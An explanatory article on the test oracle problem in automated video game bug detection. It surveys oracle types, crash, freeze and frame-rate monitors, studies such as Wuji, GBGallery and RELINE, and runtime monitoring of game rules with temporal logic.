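# The Test Oracle Problem in Automated Detection of Game Bugs

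## What is the test oracle problem, and why is it hard in games?

Testing a program means running it and judging whether it behaves correctly. A test oracle is any procedure, program or person that makes this judgement. The oracle problem is that this judgement is difficult, because most software has no way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect that is both complete and easy to apply.

Researchers and some large studios now test video games with exploring agents, which are programs that play to reach many or unusual states. Some of the many odd situations these agents reach are bugs, meaning departures from what the game's makers intended, but the system may not recognize them. For example, an agent can walk through a wall without anything in the system registering that the wall should have stopped it.

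Suppose a level has a lift beside a wall, and its designers expect players to take about 60 seconds to finish. An agent steps onto the lift at an unusual moment, and the lift pushes the character through the wall to a spot next to the exit. The level ends after 12 seconds. The game does not crash or log an error, and because the score rewards speed, the agent scores very well. Anyone who looks only at the numbers would mistake the bug for an excellent run.

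### Where the idea comes from

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr et al., 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. A few years later, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking a program's output. It could be a table, hand-calculated values, simulation results or an informal description of the design. All of these require the right answer to exist outside the program before the test begins.

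The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker studied programs that have no test oracle. People write some programs to find answers that nobody has, so testers have no known answer to compare the output with. She and a colleague named Davis proposed one remedy, the pseudo-oracle, which is a second program written independently for the same task. If the two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Weyuker also observed that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. In a game, a character with minus 40 health is a mistake even if nobody has worked out what the health should have been.

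The software tester Michael Bolton, writing on his site DevelopSense, objects to Howden's emphasis on correctness, because a passing test never proves a program correct and because the oracle may be out of date, irrelevant or buggy. He prefers to define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem when a tester meets one. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* similarly treats oracles as heuristics, which help testers make decisions but sometimes lead to the wrong ones. This account suits games better than Howden's does, because testers have no table of the right outcomes for everything a player might do in a level, only partial signs that something is wrong.

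Barr and colleagues also give a formal definition. They treat a test as a sequence of stimuli and observed responses, and an oracle D as a function from such sequences to true (acceptable) or false (not acceptable). The function is partial, which means that an oracle may have no verdict at all on some runs. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead. To judge the judge, they imagine a perfect oracle G that always gives the right answer. They then define two virtues:

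- D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything the oracle accepts really is correct.
- D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

An unsound oracle misses bugs, and an incomplete one sometimes reports correct behaviour as a bug. Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that nobody can know the ground truth, G, except in trivial cases.

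### Four kinds of oracle

The same survey sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle gets its information.

A **specified** oracle compares behaviour with an explicit statement of what should happen. The statement may be a full mathematical model or only an assertion, a condition that a programmer writes into the code and the computer checks while the program runs. A game programmer might assert that health never drops below zero, or that a certain door opens only for a player who holds the key. A condition that should hold at every moment of play is called an invariant.

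A **derived** oracle takes its standard from other material the developers already have, such as documentation, logs of earlier runs or a previous version of the program. For example, a studio can do regression testing, which checks that a new version still behaves as the earlier one did, by replaying last week's button presses in this week's build and looking for differences.

An **implicit** oracle detects failures that are wrong in nearly any program, such as crashing, freezing or running out of memory, so it requires no information about the particular game. Barr and colleagues call these failures "blatant faults", but add that the label depends on context, since behaviour that is abnormal in one system may be normal in another.

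When none of these is available, a **human** oracle has to look at the game and decide whether its behaviour is correct. This work includes writing checks and evaluating outcomes, and much research tries to reduce it by giving people fewer, shorter or more readable tests to examine.

Of the 694 publications, 317 are about specified oracles, 245 about derived oracles, 76 about implicit oracles, and 56 about handling the lack of any automated oracle. Nearly half of this literature is therefore about specified oracles, which need a written specification that game developers seldom have.

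None of the automated kinds of oracle is certain to catch the lift. A crash detector misses it because the game doesn't crash. Checks on the rules for health and doors pass because those rules aren't broken. If last week's build contained the same lift, a replay produces the same 12 seconds and the comparison shows no difference. A person would probably notice a character sliding through a wall, but only if they were watching that part of that session.

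### Reaching and recognising

Detecting a bug takes two steps. The player, human or artificial, has to get the game into the broken state, and then an oracle has to identify the state as broken. For any one bug and any one test session:

P(detected) = P(reached) × P(recognised, given reached)

The chance of detecting a bug is the chance that the agent triggers it multiplied by the chance that the oracle recognises it once triggered. Suppose an agent triggers the lift bug in 80% of sessions and the oracle recognises it in 5% of those. The chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. An agent that triggered the bug in every session would raise this only to 5%. With the original agent, an oracle that recognised the bug in half of the sessions where it was triggered would raise it to 40%.

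The rule allows the two steps to affect each other, and in practice they often do. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, note that agents run faster on data taken directly from the game than on rendered images, and that testers can turn rendering on for failures that need visual inspection. A session without rendering may reach more states, but an oracle that relies on images cannot check them.

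General software testing describes the same idea in more detail. Lecture slides from George Mason University list four conditions for observing a failure. The test must reach the faulty code, the fault must make the program's internal state incorrect, the incorrect state must spread to some output or final state, and the tester must observe part of what is incorrect. Getting a game into a broken state satisfies the first two. The other two determine whether any evidence of the fault reaches the oracle, which must still judge that evidence. In the lift example, the error spreads to an output, the finishing time, but a short finishing time looks like success.

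Some bugs are hard only to trigger, while others are also hard to recognise. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes bugs that TITAN, a testing agent guided by a language model, found in games. One of them froze the game when the player used an on-screen button. An older agent, Wuji, always used the inventory menu for the same task, so it never triggered the freeze, which any simple monitor could have recognised. In another case, a quest that required six kills counted as complete after five. Testers who follow the instructions kill all six enemies and see nothing wrong. This bug is also harder to recognise, because a "quest complete" message looks normal unless someone compares the number of kills with the number in the quest's text.

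In *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games*, Wilkins and Stathis (2022) make the same distinction, calling the two parts *exploration* and *identification*. They say exploration has received most of the recent attention, helped by progress in reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward). In many papers on exploring agents, identification relies on a few simple rules and exception handling, which works for one class of bugs. Wilkins and Stathis say there is much less work on identifying other bugs, and in their own experiment they train a program to spot visual faults on the screen.

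### From low-level faults to behavioural bugs

They also order game bugs by how hard each is to identify automatically. This ordering doesn't measure how much a bug harms the player.

| Level | Examples | What recognising it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level faults | Division by zero; an attempt to use memory that the program may not touch | An error from the hardware or operating system |
| Engine and game-state bugs | The character falls through a hole in the terrain or leaves the playable area | A written condition on values inside the game, such as the character's height |
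| Perceptual bugs | Wrong shadows, a missing texture, faulty audio | Inspection of the picture or sound that reaches the player |
| Behavioural bugs | Contradictory dialogue, a character that acts out of pattern, a story that can no longer advance | Understanding of the process or narrative |

At the second level, some checks are much harder to write than others. Checking the character's height at every step of the game loop will catch a fall through the floor. Checking that the character is exactly inside a level with an irregular shape and moving parts takes much more work, though Wilkins and Stathis consider it possible. They also identify "limited developer imagination" as a limit, since programmers can write checks only for failures they have thought of. The checks are also code, so they can fail to match the developers' intentions, just as the game can.

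At the third level, checking the internal numbers is no longer a practical way to find bugs. A game computes its shadows from huge arrays of geometry and lighting data, and nobody can write a condition on those arrays that amounts to "the shadow looks right", so someone looks at the shadow instead.

The information an oracle needs to detect the lift bug changes as the bug unfolds. For a fraction of a second, the character overlaps a solid wall. This is clipping (passing into or through an object that should be solid), a game-state error that a suitable position check would catch. Afterwards, the character is standing on an ordinary floor in the playable area, and every value is legal. But the player has skipped most of the level, and an oracle can detect that only if it has information about how the level is supposed to be played.

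### Why games are hard

That knowledge is mostly unwritten. Automated tests are one of the few places where developers record their intentions in a form that a computer can check, and game developers do little automated testing. *Untangling the Spaghetti Code in Game Development* (2026), a review of research on game programming, cites an analysis by Rzig and colleagues that found tests in only 25 of 97 open-source projects. Those tests covered about 15% of the code on average. The review also cites interviews with 19 people from 22 game projects, which suggest that small independent studios do little automated testing too.

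Even a full set of conventional tests would miss many game bugs. Butt, Sherin and colleagues (2023), in *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs*, reviewed 436 sources, kept the 189 that reported actual bugs, and derived 63 categories under eight headings. Unexpected crashes are one heading, and the others include game balance, navigation, sound and network faults. They note that gameplay can be wrong even when every function returns the correct value. For example, a weapon can do exactly the damage the code specifies and still make the game unbalanced.

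Games are also interactive and random, which makes it hard to test them the usual way, by fixing an input and writing down the expected output. Players choose thousands of inputs in a session, and many games deliberately vary their response. *Neuroevolution-Based Generation of Tests and Oracles for Games* (2022), which studies small games made in the teaching language Scratch, explains that fixed assertions can't distinguish a new state from an erroneous one when a game is heavily randomised. The problem is worse in open-world games, where the player roams a large map freely. According to *Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds* (2026), the physics simulation and the decisions of computer-controlled characters make outcomes differ even between runs that start under nominally identical conditions. The mechanics and the standard of quality also change during development, so a test may fail because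 a designer changed the jump height on purpose.

Games can also be absurd on purpose, which makes general knowledge of the world an unreliable guide to what counts as a bug. That knowledge helps a person or a program spot errors in ordinary software, but in a game, animals may talk and characters may ignore gravity. Walking on the ceiling can be a bug in one game and the main attraction of another, and a horse on a roof may be a physics error or a joke. Luo and colleagues describe VideoGlitchBench, which tests whether a program can separate true glitches from events that are unusual but valid. It contains 5,238 annotated gameplay videos from 120 games.

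A clever move can resemble a bug for much the same reason. If a player stacks crates against a fence and climbs over it, the designers may have hoped for that solution, or they may never have imagined it and not want it in the game. A recording of the climb looks the same either way. An exploit is a bug or oversight that a player or algorithm uses to gain score, progress or speed, so the climb is an exploit if the designers did not intend it and the player gains by it. Similarly, the 12 seconds in the lift example are a reason to investigate but do not prove there is a bug, because a designer might have hidden a shortcut there for skilled players.

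### What developers said in 2022

Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo (2022), in *Towards Automated Video Game Testing*, compared the research on automated game testing with the views of people who make games. They collected 166 papers from 2004 to 2021. Of these, 80 presented a practical solution with at least one automated step, and 53 used machine learning. They found that the machine-learning papers concentrated on the model's performance and neglected the testing. These papers often had no oracle, or the researchers made one by hand after the agents had finished playing. Few papers discussed oracles at all.

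Butt and colleagues found something similar when they graded the 78 academic studies in their review. Twenty of the studies did not clearly explain how they detected bugs.

In the second half of their work, Politowski and colleagues asked developers to rate seven published techniques. Only 12 people, recruited through online forums, answered, so the percentages mean little and the comments are more interesting. All 12 tested by playing the game themselves, and none used scripts to do it. They mostly looked for crashes and for places where the player gets stuck, followed by graphical, collision and performance problems. They most wanted an agent that traverses a complex 3D environment and reaches areas that should be closed. They thought the most feasible technique was one that plays an adventure game through to the end and reports crashes, freezes and soft locks, which are states in which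 the game still runs but can no longer be completed. One respondent thought it would be useful as a quick check on each new build but for little else.

Their doubts were mostly about the cost of training agents, building the testing tools, and paying engineers, who are more expensive than testers. One objection was about recognizing bugs. A study had measured its agents on bugs the researchers had defined beforehand, and a respondent replied, "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about". Most respondents expected game companies to still be testing by hand ten years later.

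The call for better oracles therefore came more from the researchers and their reading of the literature than from the developers. Politowski and colleagues urged the field to state what each test is for and what decides its outcome, and to publish the code. They also claimed that humans "trivially" spot inconsistencies and odd behaviour, but did not test this.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

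To compare oracles, we need to count their mistakes. A false alarm reports correct behaviour as a bug. Precision is the share of reports that describe real bugs, and recall is the share of existing bugs that are reported. If a game has 20 bugs and a tester files 10 reports, 6 describing different real bugs and 4 that are false alarms, precision is 60% and recall is 30%.

An oracle can easily achieve high precision or high recall if it gives up the other. An oracle that reports only crashes will have high precision but miss most of what Butt and colleagues catalogued. Flagging every frame gives perfect recall, but the reports are useless because they don't distinguish frames with bugs from frames without them.

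Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute because most of what happens in a game is fine. If 10 of 1,000 clips show a bug, a program that never reports anything has 99% accuracy and zero recall. When bugs are this rare, even an oracle that seems good can raise mostly false alarms. A program that catches 9 of the 10 bugs and wrongly flags 5% of the correct clips will raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its reports are real. Luo and colleagues cite a trial on 41 hours of game video in which a model that reads both images and text had an accuracy of 0.72 but an average precision of 0.50. Someone had to look at everything the model flagged, and about half of it was not a fault.

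Recall is also hard to measure because it depends on the total number of bugs, which nobody knows for a real game. Researchers get around this by planting bugs. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), an agent plays quests in a game with planted bugs and reports problems, without access to the source code or the list of bugs. A second language model, which has both, judges each report. A report that matches the list counts as a true positive. If a report matches nothing on the list but the judge can confirm it as an unintended bug, the agent gets credit for an "extra" one. Reports that the evidence contradicts are false positives, and those the judge can't resolve are inconclusive. Scoring the agent therefore requires a second oracle, even though the planted bugs are known.

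Planted bugs also help expose faults in the oracle itself, which testers seldom examine. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) observes that every test run uses the oracle without testing it, so its faults go undetected. It proposes injecting faults on purpose and checking whether the oracle detects them.

Studies also differ in what their recall figure covers. If researchers give an oracle recordings already known to contain bugs, they measure only the second factor in the formula, the probability of recognising a bug after reaching it. An agent that has to find the bugs itself is scored on the product of both factors, so its recall will be lower even if it recognises bugs just as well.

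## What do crashes, freezes and slowdowns reveal?

Implicit oracles check that a game keeps running, responds to the player and renders frames fast enough to look smooth. The same monitor works on both racing and role-playing games, so most exploring agents can use one with little extra effort.

### Crashes and internal errors

The simplest crash oracle is a separate program that checks whether the operating system still lists the game as running. *GBGallery* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of real bugs from commercial games, uses this check. False alarms are rare because games are almost never designed to close in the middle of play. Most come from the test setup. For example, an agent that tries every button will eventually choose "Quit", so the monitor should also check the exit code, a number that shows whether the program closed normally.

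A crash usually also leaves a call stack, a list of the functions that were active at the time, which helps a programmer find the fault and lets testers group many similar reports together. The test is worth repeating after a fix. *Agents in the Sandbox* (2025), which describes agents that reproduce crash bugs in Minecraft, notes that crashes tend to come back even after an update meant to remove them. One developer it cites blamed a lack of testing time.

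Many errors don't end the program. In languages such as C#, an invalid operation raises an exception, which stops the current function and passes control to any code written to handle it. If no code handles the exception, some game engines, including Unity, log it and continue to the next frame. The player might notice only that a door stays shut, because the rest of its script never ran. Checking whether the process is still running won't detect this error, but searching the log for exceptions will.

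Memory errors can be even harder to notice. A C++ program can write past the end of a block of memory, or use a block it has already released. The damage may appear minutes later in an unrelated part of the game, or never. A memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer checks each memory access and normally stops the program at the first illegal one. False alarms are rare here too, because C++ forbids such accesses in any game. The checks slow the game, so an agent gets through less play per hour.

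Engine programmers can also write assertions that suit any game. The most useful ones check for invalid numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, dividing zero by zero usually gives a value called NaN ("not a number") instead of an error. Arithmetic with NaN nearly always gives NaN, so a NaN speed soon corrupts a character's position. If health is NaN, a check for whether it is at or below zero is false, so the character cannot die. Asserting that every position, speed and rotation is a finite number catches NaN in those values early. Checking that health stays below 100, however, needs an assertion written for a particular game.

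None of these checks examines the picture on the screen. Luo and colleagues cite a study of bug reports at NetEase, a Chinese games company, which found that graphical glitches were common and that tests checking only for crashes missed them.

### Frozen frames and timeouts

A game can also hang, meaning its process still exists but does nothing. To detect this, programmers can have the game's main loop add one to a counter every frame. If the counter does not change for ten seconds, the monitor reports a hang.

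Testers without access to the code can compare screenshots instead, but identical screenshots are weaker evidence of a freeze because a pause menu also looks the same until someone presses a key. The monitor can press a key and check whether anything changes, although a cutscene may be designed to ignore it. The counter can miss a different failure, because it keeps rising if the game draws new frames but no longer accepts input.

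A timeout covers more cases by limiting how long an action, a loading screen or a whole level may take. No finite wait can prove that a program will never finish, so the limit is a compromise. A short limit flags slow loading as a freeze, while a long one wastes machine time on games that have frozen.

Li and colleagues found stuck games hard to detect in general. One of their checks is a time limit on particular actions. Because they knew what triggered each stuck bug in their collection, they also added checks for those exact conditions. This works well in a benchmark, but a studio can't write such checks for a bug it hasn't found yet.

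### Wuji's four oracles

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Wuji*, combined such checks with agents that learn to play. They analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and proposed four oracles on that basis. Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022), in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, summarise what each one looks for:

- **Crash:** the game stops working.
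- **Stuck:** the agent cannot win.
- **Logical:** the game reaches an invalid state.
- **Balance:** the game is too easy or too hard.

According to Tufano and colleagues, rules of thumb can find possible crashes, stuck states and balance problems, but developers may have to define the oracle for logical bugs by hand. For a new game, someone therefore has to specify which states are invalid and set a numeric threshold for "too hard".

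The testing tool, also called Wuji, starts with a population of neural networks that play at random. An evolutionary algorithm keeps their play varied, and reinforcement learning makes them better at completing missions. The tool balances winning against exploring because an agent that can't complete a difficult mission never reaches the bugs behind it, while an agent trained only to win may never leave the efficient route.

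Zheng and colleagues tested Wuji on a simple maze game and two popular commercial games. In the commercial games, Wuji found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed. These bugs are better evidence for the oracles than planted bugs would be, though three is a small number.

*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2022) uses a maze containing 25 artificial bugs. Each bug is just a position with no direct effect on play, and an agent that reaches the position has detected the bug. The number of bugs found therefore measures only exploration, so this version of the maze is a poor test of whether an agent can recognise a bug.

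*Automatic Bug Detection in Games using LSTM Networks* (2023) points out that Wuji's rules also don't cover perceptual and behavioural bugs, the two hardest levels in Wilkins and Stathis's ordering.

### When an agent stops making progress

Researchers use the word "stuck" for several things. Li and colleagues use it when the interface or a background service has stopped and the user can't continue. ICARUS, an adventure-game player included in the survey by Politowski and colleagues, looks for soft locks as well as freezes. In Tufano and colleagues' summary of Wuji, a stuck agent is one that cannot win, which may reflect the agent's limitations more than a fault in the game.

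Suppose a door needs a key, and the key has fallen through the floor. An agent walks around the room for ten minutes without opening the door. In a working copy of the game, the key is behind a curtain, but another agent never looks there and also spends ten minutes walking around. The two logs could look almost identical.

If agents often play badly, most reports of a soft lock will be wrong. In 100 sessions, for example, one might contain a real soft lock while the agent gets lost in 20 others. A timeout would report all 21, so its precision would be about 5%. Getting stuck was harmless when Tufano and colleagues measured normal rendering times in a racing game, where they ended any run in which the kart got stuck against an obstacle.

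One remedy is to let several agents try from the same saved position. If any of them gets through, the first agent was probably just lost. If all of them fail, a soft lock is more likely, and the more the agents differ, the stronger the evidence. If five agents each got lost 20% of the time and their failures were independent, all five would get lost only about once in 3,000 attempts. But agents with the same training tend to share habits, so their failures are not independent. Li and colleagues observed that learning agents settle into a fixed way of playing after a while. This remedy therefore requires building or training different agents, as well as extra play.

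Another is to backtrack. The tester restores a position from before progress stopped and lets the agent try again. If the agent can finish from the position saved at minute four but never from the one at minute five, whatever happened in between is worth checking. Lu, Stevenson and Verwey use saved positions in a related way in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*. Their method stores checkpoints across a map and explores onward from promising ones to find bugs such as players falling through the floor or getting stuck in walls. Backtracking needs a game that can save and restore its entire state. An ordinary save file may record only the player's items and the last checkpoint, and loading it could remove the fault without the tester noticing.

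The last remedy is a known solution, such as a recording of someone finishing the level. If the same actions no longer work, either the level has changed or something has broken. A successful replay shows that the level can be completed from the start, but it doesn't rule out a bug in the unusual state where the agent got stuck. The solution also needs updating whenever designers make a change such as moving a door, and random events can make a replay fail even when there is no bug. TITAN, from *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, uses a language model to reason over a memory of earlier play, which might also help diagnose why an agent is stuck.

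### What 76 real bugs show

GBGallery gives a better idea of how much the general oracles can catch. Li and colleagues selected 76 real bugs from the development records of five NetEase games, including a basketball game and a tower-defence game. They put the bugs back into working versions of the games, with a switch to turn each one on or off, and gave each bug an oracle suited to its type.

They then compared five ways of playing. One agent chose its actions at random, three used reinforcement learning, and the fifth was Wuji. One of the three reinforcement learning agents earned an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which the researchers call curiosity. Each technique had 12 hours per game, and they repeated every run five times.

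Wuji found the most bugs, but only 23% on average. The curious agent found almost as many, and the random agent found 15%. The table converts Wuji's percentages into numbers of bugs.

| Type of bug | Bugs in the collection | What the oracle checks | Average found by Wuji | Missed by all five techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10 | Whether the process has ended | 2.2 | 4 |
| Stuck | 7 | Time limits and known trigger conditions | 1.4 | 3 |
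| Game logic | 39 | Assertions about the game's rules | 9.8 | 18 |
| Balance | 15 | Limits on values such as health or completion time | 2.2 | 9 |
| Display | 5 | Whether the player's copy and the server agree | 2.0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **76** | | **17.6** | **36** |

Only 17 of the 76 bugs are crashes or stuck states, so even an agent that reached every bug would detect at most 22% of them with general oracles alone. Wuji found 17.6 bugs on average, of which 3.6 were crashes or stuck states. With only general oracles, the same sessions would have reached the other 14 bugs without detecting them.

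All the techniques missed the same 36 bugs. Li and colleagues attribute these misses to weak exploration and to trigger conditions that are hard to meet. They don't count any bugs that an agent reached but an oracle failed to recognise, and such cases were unlikely because they wrote the oracles knowing what each bug was. The experiment therefore provides much more evidence about reaching bugs than about recognising unfamiliar ones.

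Some of the missed bugs would have been trivial to recognise. In the tower-defence game, opening a treasure box awarded after a match crashes the game. Any crash monitor would have detected the crash, but none of the five techniques triggered it. In the tank game, a healing skill meant for friendly tanks also heals enemies within range. A player can see this only by using the skill close to an enemy, where tanks seldom survive for long.

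The random agent found the fewest bugs overall, but it found some that the others missed. In one, the screen shows a total attack power of 10 instead of zero after the player destroys every tower. The learning agents never found this bug because they were rewarded for building towers and penalized for destroying them.

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that has run, is a poor guide to testing progress. It often stopped rising within the first 30 minutes of a 12-hour run. In three of the five games, the number of bugs found was more closely related to the share of distinct game states an agent visited than to either measure of code coverage. This fits the examples above, since the code that displays attack power runs all the time but goes wrong only when there are no towers.

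GBGallery also draws its bugs from company records and includes only those that developers had already fixed. Since someone had noticed every one of these bugs, the collection can't show how many went unnoticed. Its 22% is a share of known bugs, and the share among all bugs may be different.

### Frame rate as an oracle

A game can work correctly but run too slowly. Frame rate is the number of pictures a game draws per second, so at 60 frames per second it has about 16.7 milliseconds for each picture. The simplest performance oracle sets a minimum frame rate and reports every place where the game falls below it. The measurement is objective, but it depends on the computer, the graphics settings and whatever else the machine is doing.

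Tufano and colleagues developed RELINE, a method that trains an agent to find slowdowns by rewarding it both for playing well and for reaching places where the frame rate drops. They first tested it on two simple games with artificial performance bugs. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the RELINE agent visited all four bugs in an average of 879 out of 1,000 games, compared with 25 for an agent trained only to play. As in the maze, each bug was a position in the game, so the trial tested whether the agent could reach the bugs, not whether it could recognize them.

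The main study used *SuperTuxKart*, an open-source racing game, with no planted bugs. To define "slow", the researchers had an ordinary racing agent drive 300 times and took 48,825 measurements of how long the game needed to draw four frames. They set the limit at the average plus five standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average). If the times follow a bell curve, almost no normal measurement exceeds that limit. They then raised it slightly, to 18.36 milliseconds for four frames, because training puts extra load on the machine.

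They also checked that the signal was repeatable. An agent performed exactly the same actions 300 times, and the slowdowns occurred at about the same points in each run. In the final count, they classed a place on the track as slow only if it exceeded the limit on more than half of an agent's visits.

After training, each agent played 1,000 races. RELINE found 173 slow places, the ordinary racing agent found 33 and a random agent found 90. The random agent's count overstates its performance, because it could barely drive and all its slow places were near the starting line. RELINE's slow places were also more consistent. The median one exceeded the limit on 99% of visits, compared with 76% for the random agent. One of the slow events RELINE found was a crash into a sheep.

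These slowdowns may not be bugs. The limit is about 218 frames per second, which Tufano and colleagues call more than enough for any human player, and even the slowest measurement was about 61 frames per second. They used a powerful server and the lowest graphics settings, so an ordinary computer would run the game much more slowly, but they acknowledge that the limit may not identify problems that matter. The 173 places are therefore candidates for a developer to examine, and Tufano and colleagues report no precision figure for them.

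A limit based on averages finds only places that are slow compared with the rest of the game, so it would miss a game that runs at 15 frames per second throughout. A fixed minimum frame rate would catch that. A studio could use both, checking the fixed minimum on the kind of computer its players own.

### The lift again

The lift that pushes a character through a wall triggers none of these signals. The log contains no exception, and the program makes no illegal use of memory. The character's position changes abruptly, but its coordinates are always ordinary numbers. New frames keep appearing at the normal rate. A timeout doesn't catch the bug either, because it flags only runs that take too long, and the level ends after 12 seconds.

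The opposite check would work, such as the balance oracle in GBGallery that tests whether a player has finished a task faster than should be possible. With a minimum of, say, 30 seconds for this level, it would flag the run. But someone who knows the level has to choose that minimum.

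## How can a game's rules be turned into automatic checks?

More than half of the 76 bugs in GBGallery break a game's own rules, so crash and freeze monitors miss them. To catch them automatically, a programmer has to write the rules in a form that a computer can check during play.

### Checks on a single moment

The simplest check is an assertion about the game's state at one moment, such as "coins are never negative". A programmer can put it in the function that changes the number of coins, where it runs at every purchase and identifies the faulty one. Putting it in the main loop, where it runs every frame, also catches changes made by code that bypasses the function, but shows only that something went wrong since the last frame.

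An assertion can also compare two values. A check that the player has enough kills when the quest ends would catch the quest bug that TITAN found, where five kills counted as six. But whether it catches such a bug depends on where it gets the required number. If a designer typed 6 in the quest's text and 5 in its data, a check that reads the data would use the same number as the game and miss the bug.

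Some faults can't be detected from a single moment of play. *Etude de faisabilité du runtime monitoring dans les jeux vidéo* (Varvaressos, 2014), a master's thesis on monitoring games, gives an example from earlier work by Lewis, Whitehead and Wardrip-Fruin. If a character jumps too high, a check can detect the fault from its current position alone. If the character jumps to a normal height and stays in the air, each position is legal, so the check needs information about earlier moments to detect that it hasn't come down.

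### Checks before and after an action

A check can include earlier moments by comparing the game before and after an action. The game studio Eidos-Montréal describes a testing agent that follows a list of places to visit and things to do there. Just before the agent attacks an enemy, the test records values such as the player's kill count. When the enemy dies, a second function checks that the count has risen by one. The test also fails if the enemy does not die within a time limit.

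The studio attaches these checks to the action rather than to a script of button presses, so they run whenever the agent attacks, even if an unexpected enemy has interrupted its plan. A new test needs only a new list of places and actions.

### Rules about order

Other rules cover longer stretches of play. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for such rules that treats a run as a sequence of events or states. The examples below need only two of its operators and a symbol from ordinary logic:

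- **G** (always): the condition holds at every point from now on.
- **X** (next): the condition holds at the next point.
- **∀** (for all): the condition holds for every object of some kind.

An arrow means "if … then", so the rule G(OpenChest → X GainItem) means that whenever the player opens a chest, the next event must be gaining an item.

A runtime monitor is a program that tracks events during play and updates its verdict on each rule. After the events Jump, OpenChest, Jump, the verdict is false, and later events can't change it. After Jump, OpenChest, GainItem, the verdict is inconclusive, because the rule could still be broken if the player opens another chest. A monitor can detect a violation of an "always" rule like this, but it can't prove that the rule will never be broken.

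### Monitoring *Infinite Mario Bros.*

Varvaressos, Vaillancourt and colleagues (2013), in *Runtime Monitoring of Temporal Logic Properties in a Platform Game*, tried this on *Infinite Mario Bros.*, an open-source remake of a Nintendo platform game with 6,500 lines of code. They inserted instructions at about 30 places in the code to report events such as jumps and deaths, with details such as the enemy's identification number. An existing monitor called BeepBeep then checked the events against their rules. One rule concerns the fireballs that Mario throws:

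G(name = EnemyFireballDeath → X(name = FireballDisappear))

One rule is that whenever a fireball kills an enemy, the next event the game reports must be the fireball's disappearance, so that it can't hit something else. The disappearance doesn't have to come in the next frame, but if the game reports a jump first, the rule raises a false alarm even though the fireball vanished correctly. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to know the order in which the game reports events.

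Another rule concerns enemies with wings, which should lose their wings when Mario first lands on them, and not die:

G((name = Stomp ∧ isWinged = true) → ∀x ∈ id : X(id = x → name ≠ EnemyDead))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ≠ means "is not". Under this rule, if Mario stomps on a winged enemy x and the next event concerns x, that event must not be its death. The "for all" part matches the enemy's number across the two events. Without it, the rule would fail if some other enemy died right after the stomp. Varvaressos and colleagues found that LTL without "for all" could express only the simplest rules of the game.

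This formula has a gap too. If Mario jumps right after the stomp, the formula checks only the jump, so the enemy could wrongly die one event later without violating it. Forbidding the enemy's death for the rest of the game would be worse, because a second stomp is supposed to kill it. A complete rule would forbid the death only until something attacks the enemy again.

The monitor ran inside the game, so it had to finish within a single frame, which lasts about 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second and 17 at 60. Checking an event against ten rules could take 9 milliseconds, leaving about 24 milliseconds of the frame at the slower rate but only about 8 at the faster one. An ordinary session produced only about 2.9 events per second, which surprised the researchers, and they noticed no slowdown.

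When play broke a rule, the monitor recorded the rule's name, the time and the events that led up to the violation in a database. The researchers planted all the bugs, for example by deleting instructions that handle the deaths of some enemies. They also wrote the rules, so the experiment shows that a monitor can check such rules during play, but not how many unexpected bugs the rules would catch.

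### Larger games and real bugs

Inserting instructions by hand becomes impractical in a big game. Varvaressos's thesis mentions a commercial strategy game with 3 million lines of code. At the density used for *Infinite Mario Bros.*, that game would need almost 14,000 insertions.

Varvaressos, Lavoie and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Bug Finding in Video Games*, avoided this by using the game loop, the part of a program that updates everything in the game many times a second. Code added there can send the monitor a snapshot of all the characters and objects at each update. They monitored five games, and some of the bugs came from the games' own bug-tracking databases. The thesis gives details for four games:

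| Game | Type | Lines of code | Source of the bugs | Share of running time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Infinite Mario Bros.* | Platform | 6,500 | Planted | About 1.5% |
| *Pyramid Rising 2* | Resource management | Unknown | Fixed bugs put back in | About 5% |
| *Pingus* | Puzzle | 40,000 | Planted | About 6.7% |
| *Bos Wars* | Real-time strategy | 113,000 | Bugs still in the game | About 7% |

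The first two games used inserted events, and the last two used snapshots. In *Pingus*, where the player guides penguins to an exit, using snapshots meant changing the code in one place instead of an estimated 100 or more. The monitor for the last two games was a separate program, so adding rules didn't slow the game. Varvaressos estimated that it could check more than 50 rules as complex as the thesis's hardest one at 60 frames per second. The hardest rule required that a penguin falling at a deadly speed must next be still falling, drowning or hitting the ground.

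Snapshots also make "next" mean the next state of the whole game, so an unrelated jump can no longer come between two linked events. But the monitor misses anything that begins and ends between two snapshots.

*Bos Wars* provides the best evidence, because its bugs were real and nobody had fixed them. In one, workers ordered to repair nearby buildings would repair a building that the player was trying to dismantle for materials. Each job was normal on its own, so the rule was that no building may be the target of both at once, and the monitor detected the violation. But Varvaressos wrote this rule from a bug report, after a person had already recognised the problem. Such a rule is most useful for checking every later session for the same bug.

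### When checking a rule is easier than implementing it

DeLap, Knutsson and colleagues (2004) argue in *Is Runtime Verification Applicable to Cheat Detection?* that checking a rule can be much simpler than implementing it, so a separate check can be useful even when the game's code is already supposed to enforce the rule. Their example is a bug that players of online games exploit to duplicate money.

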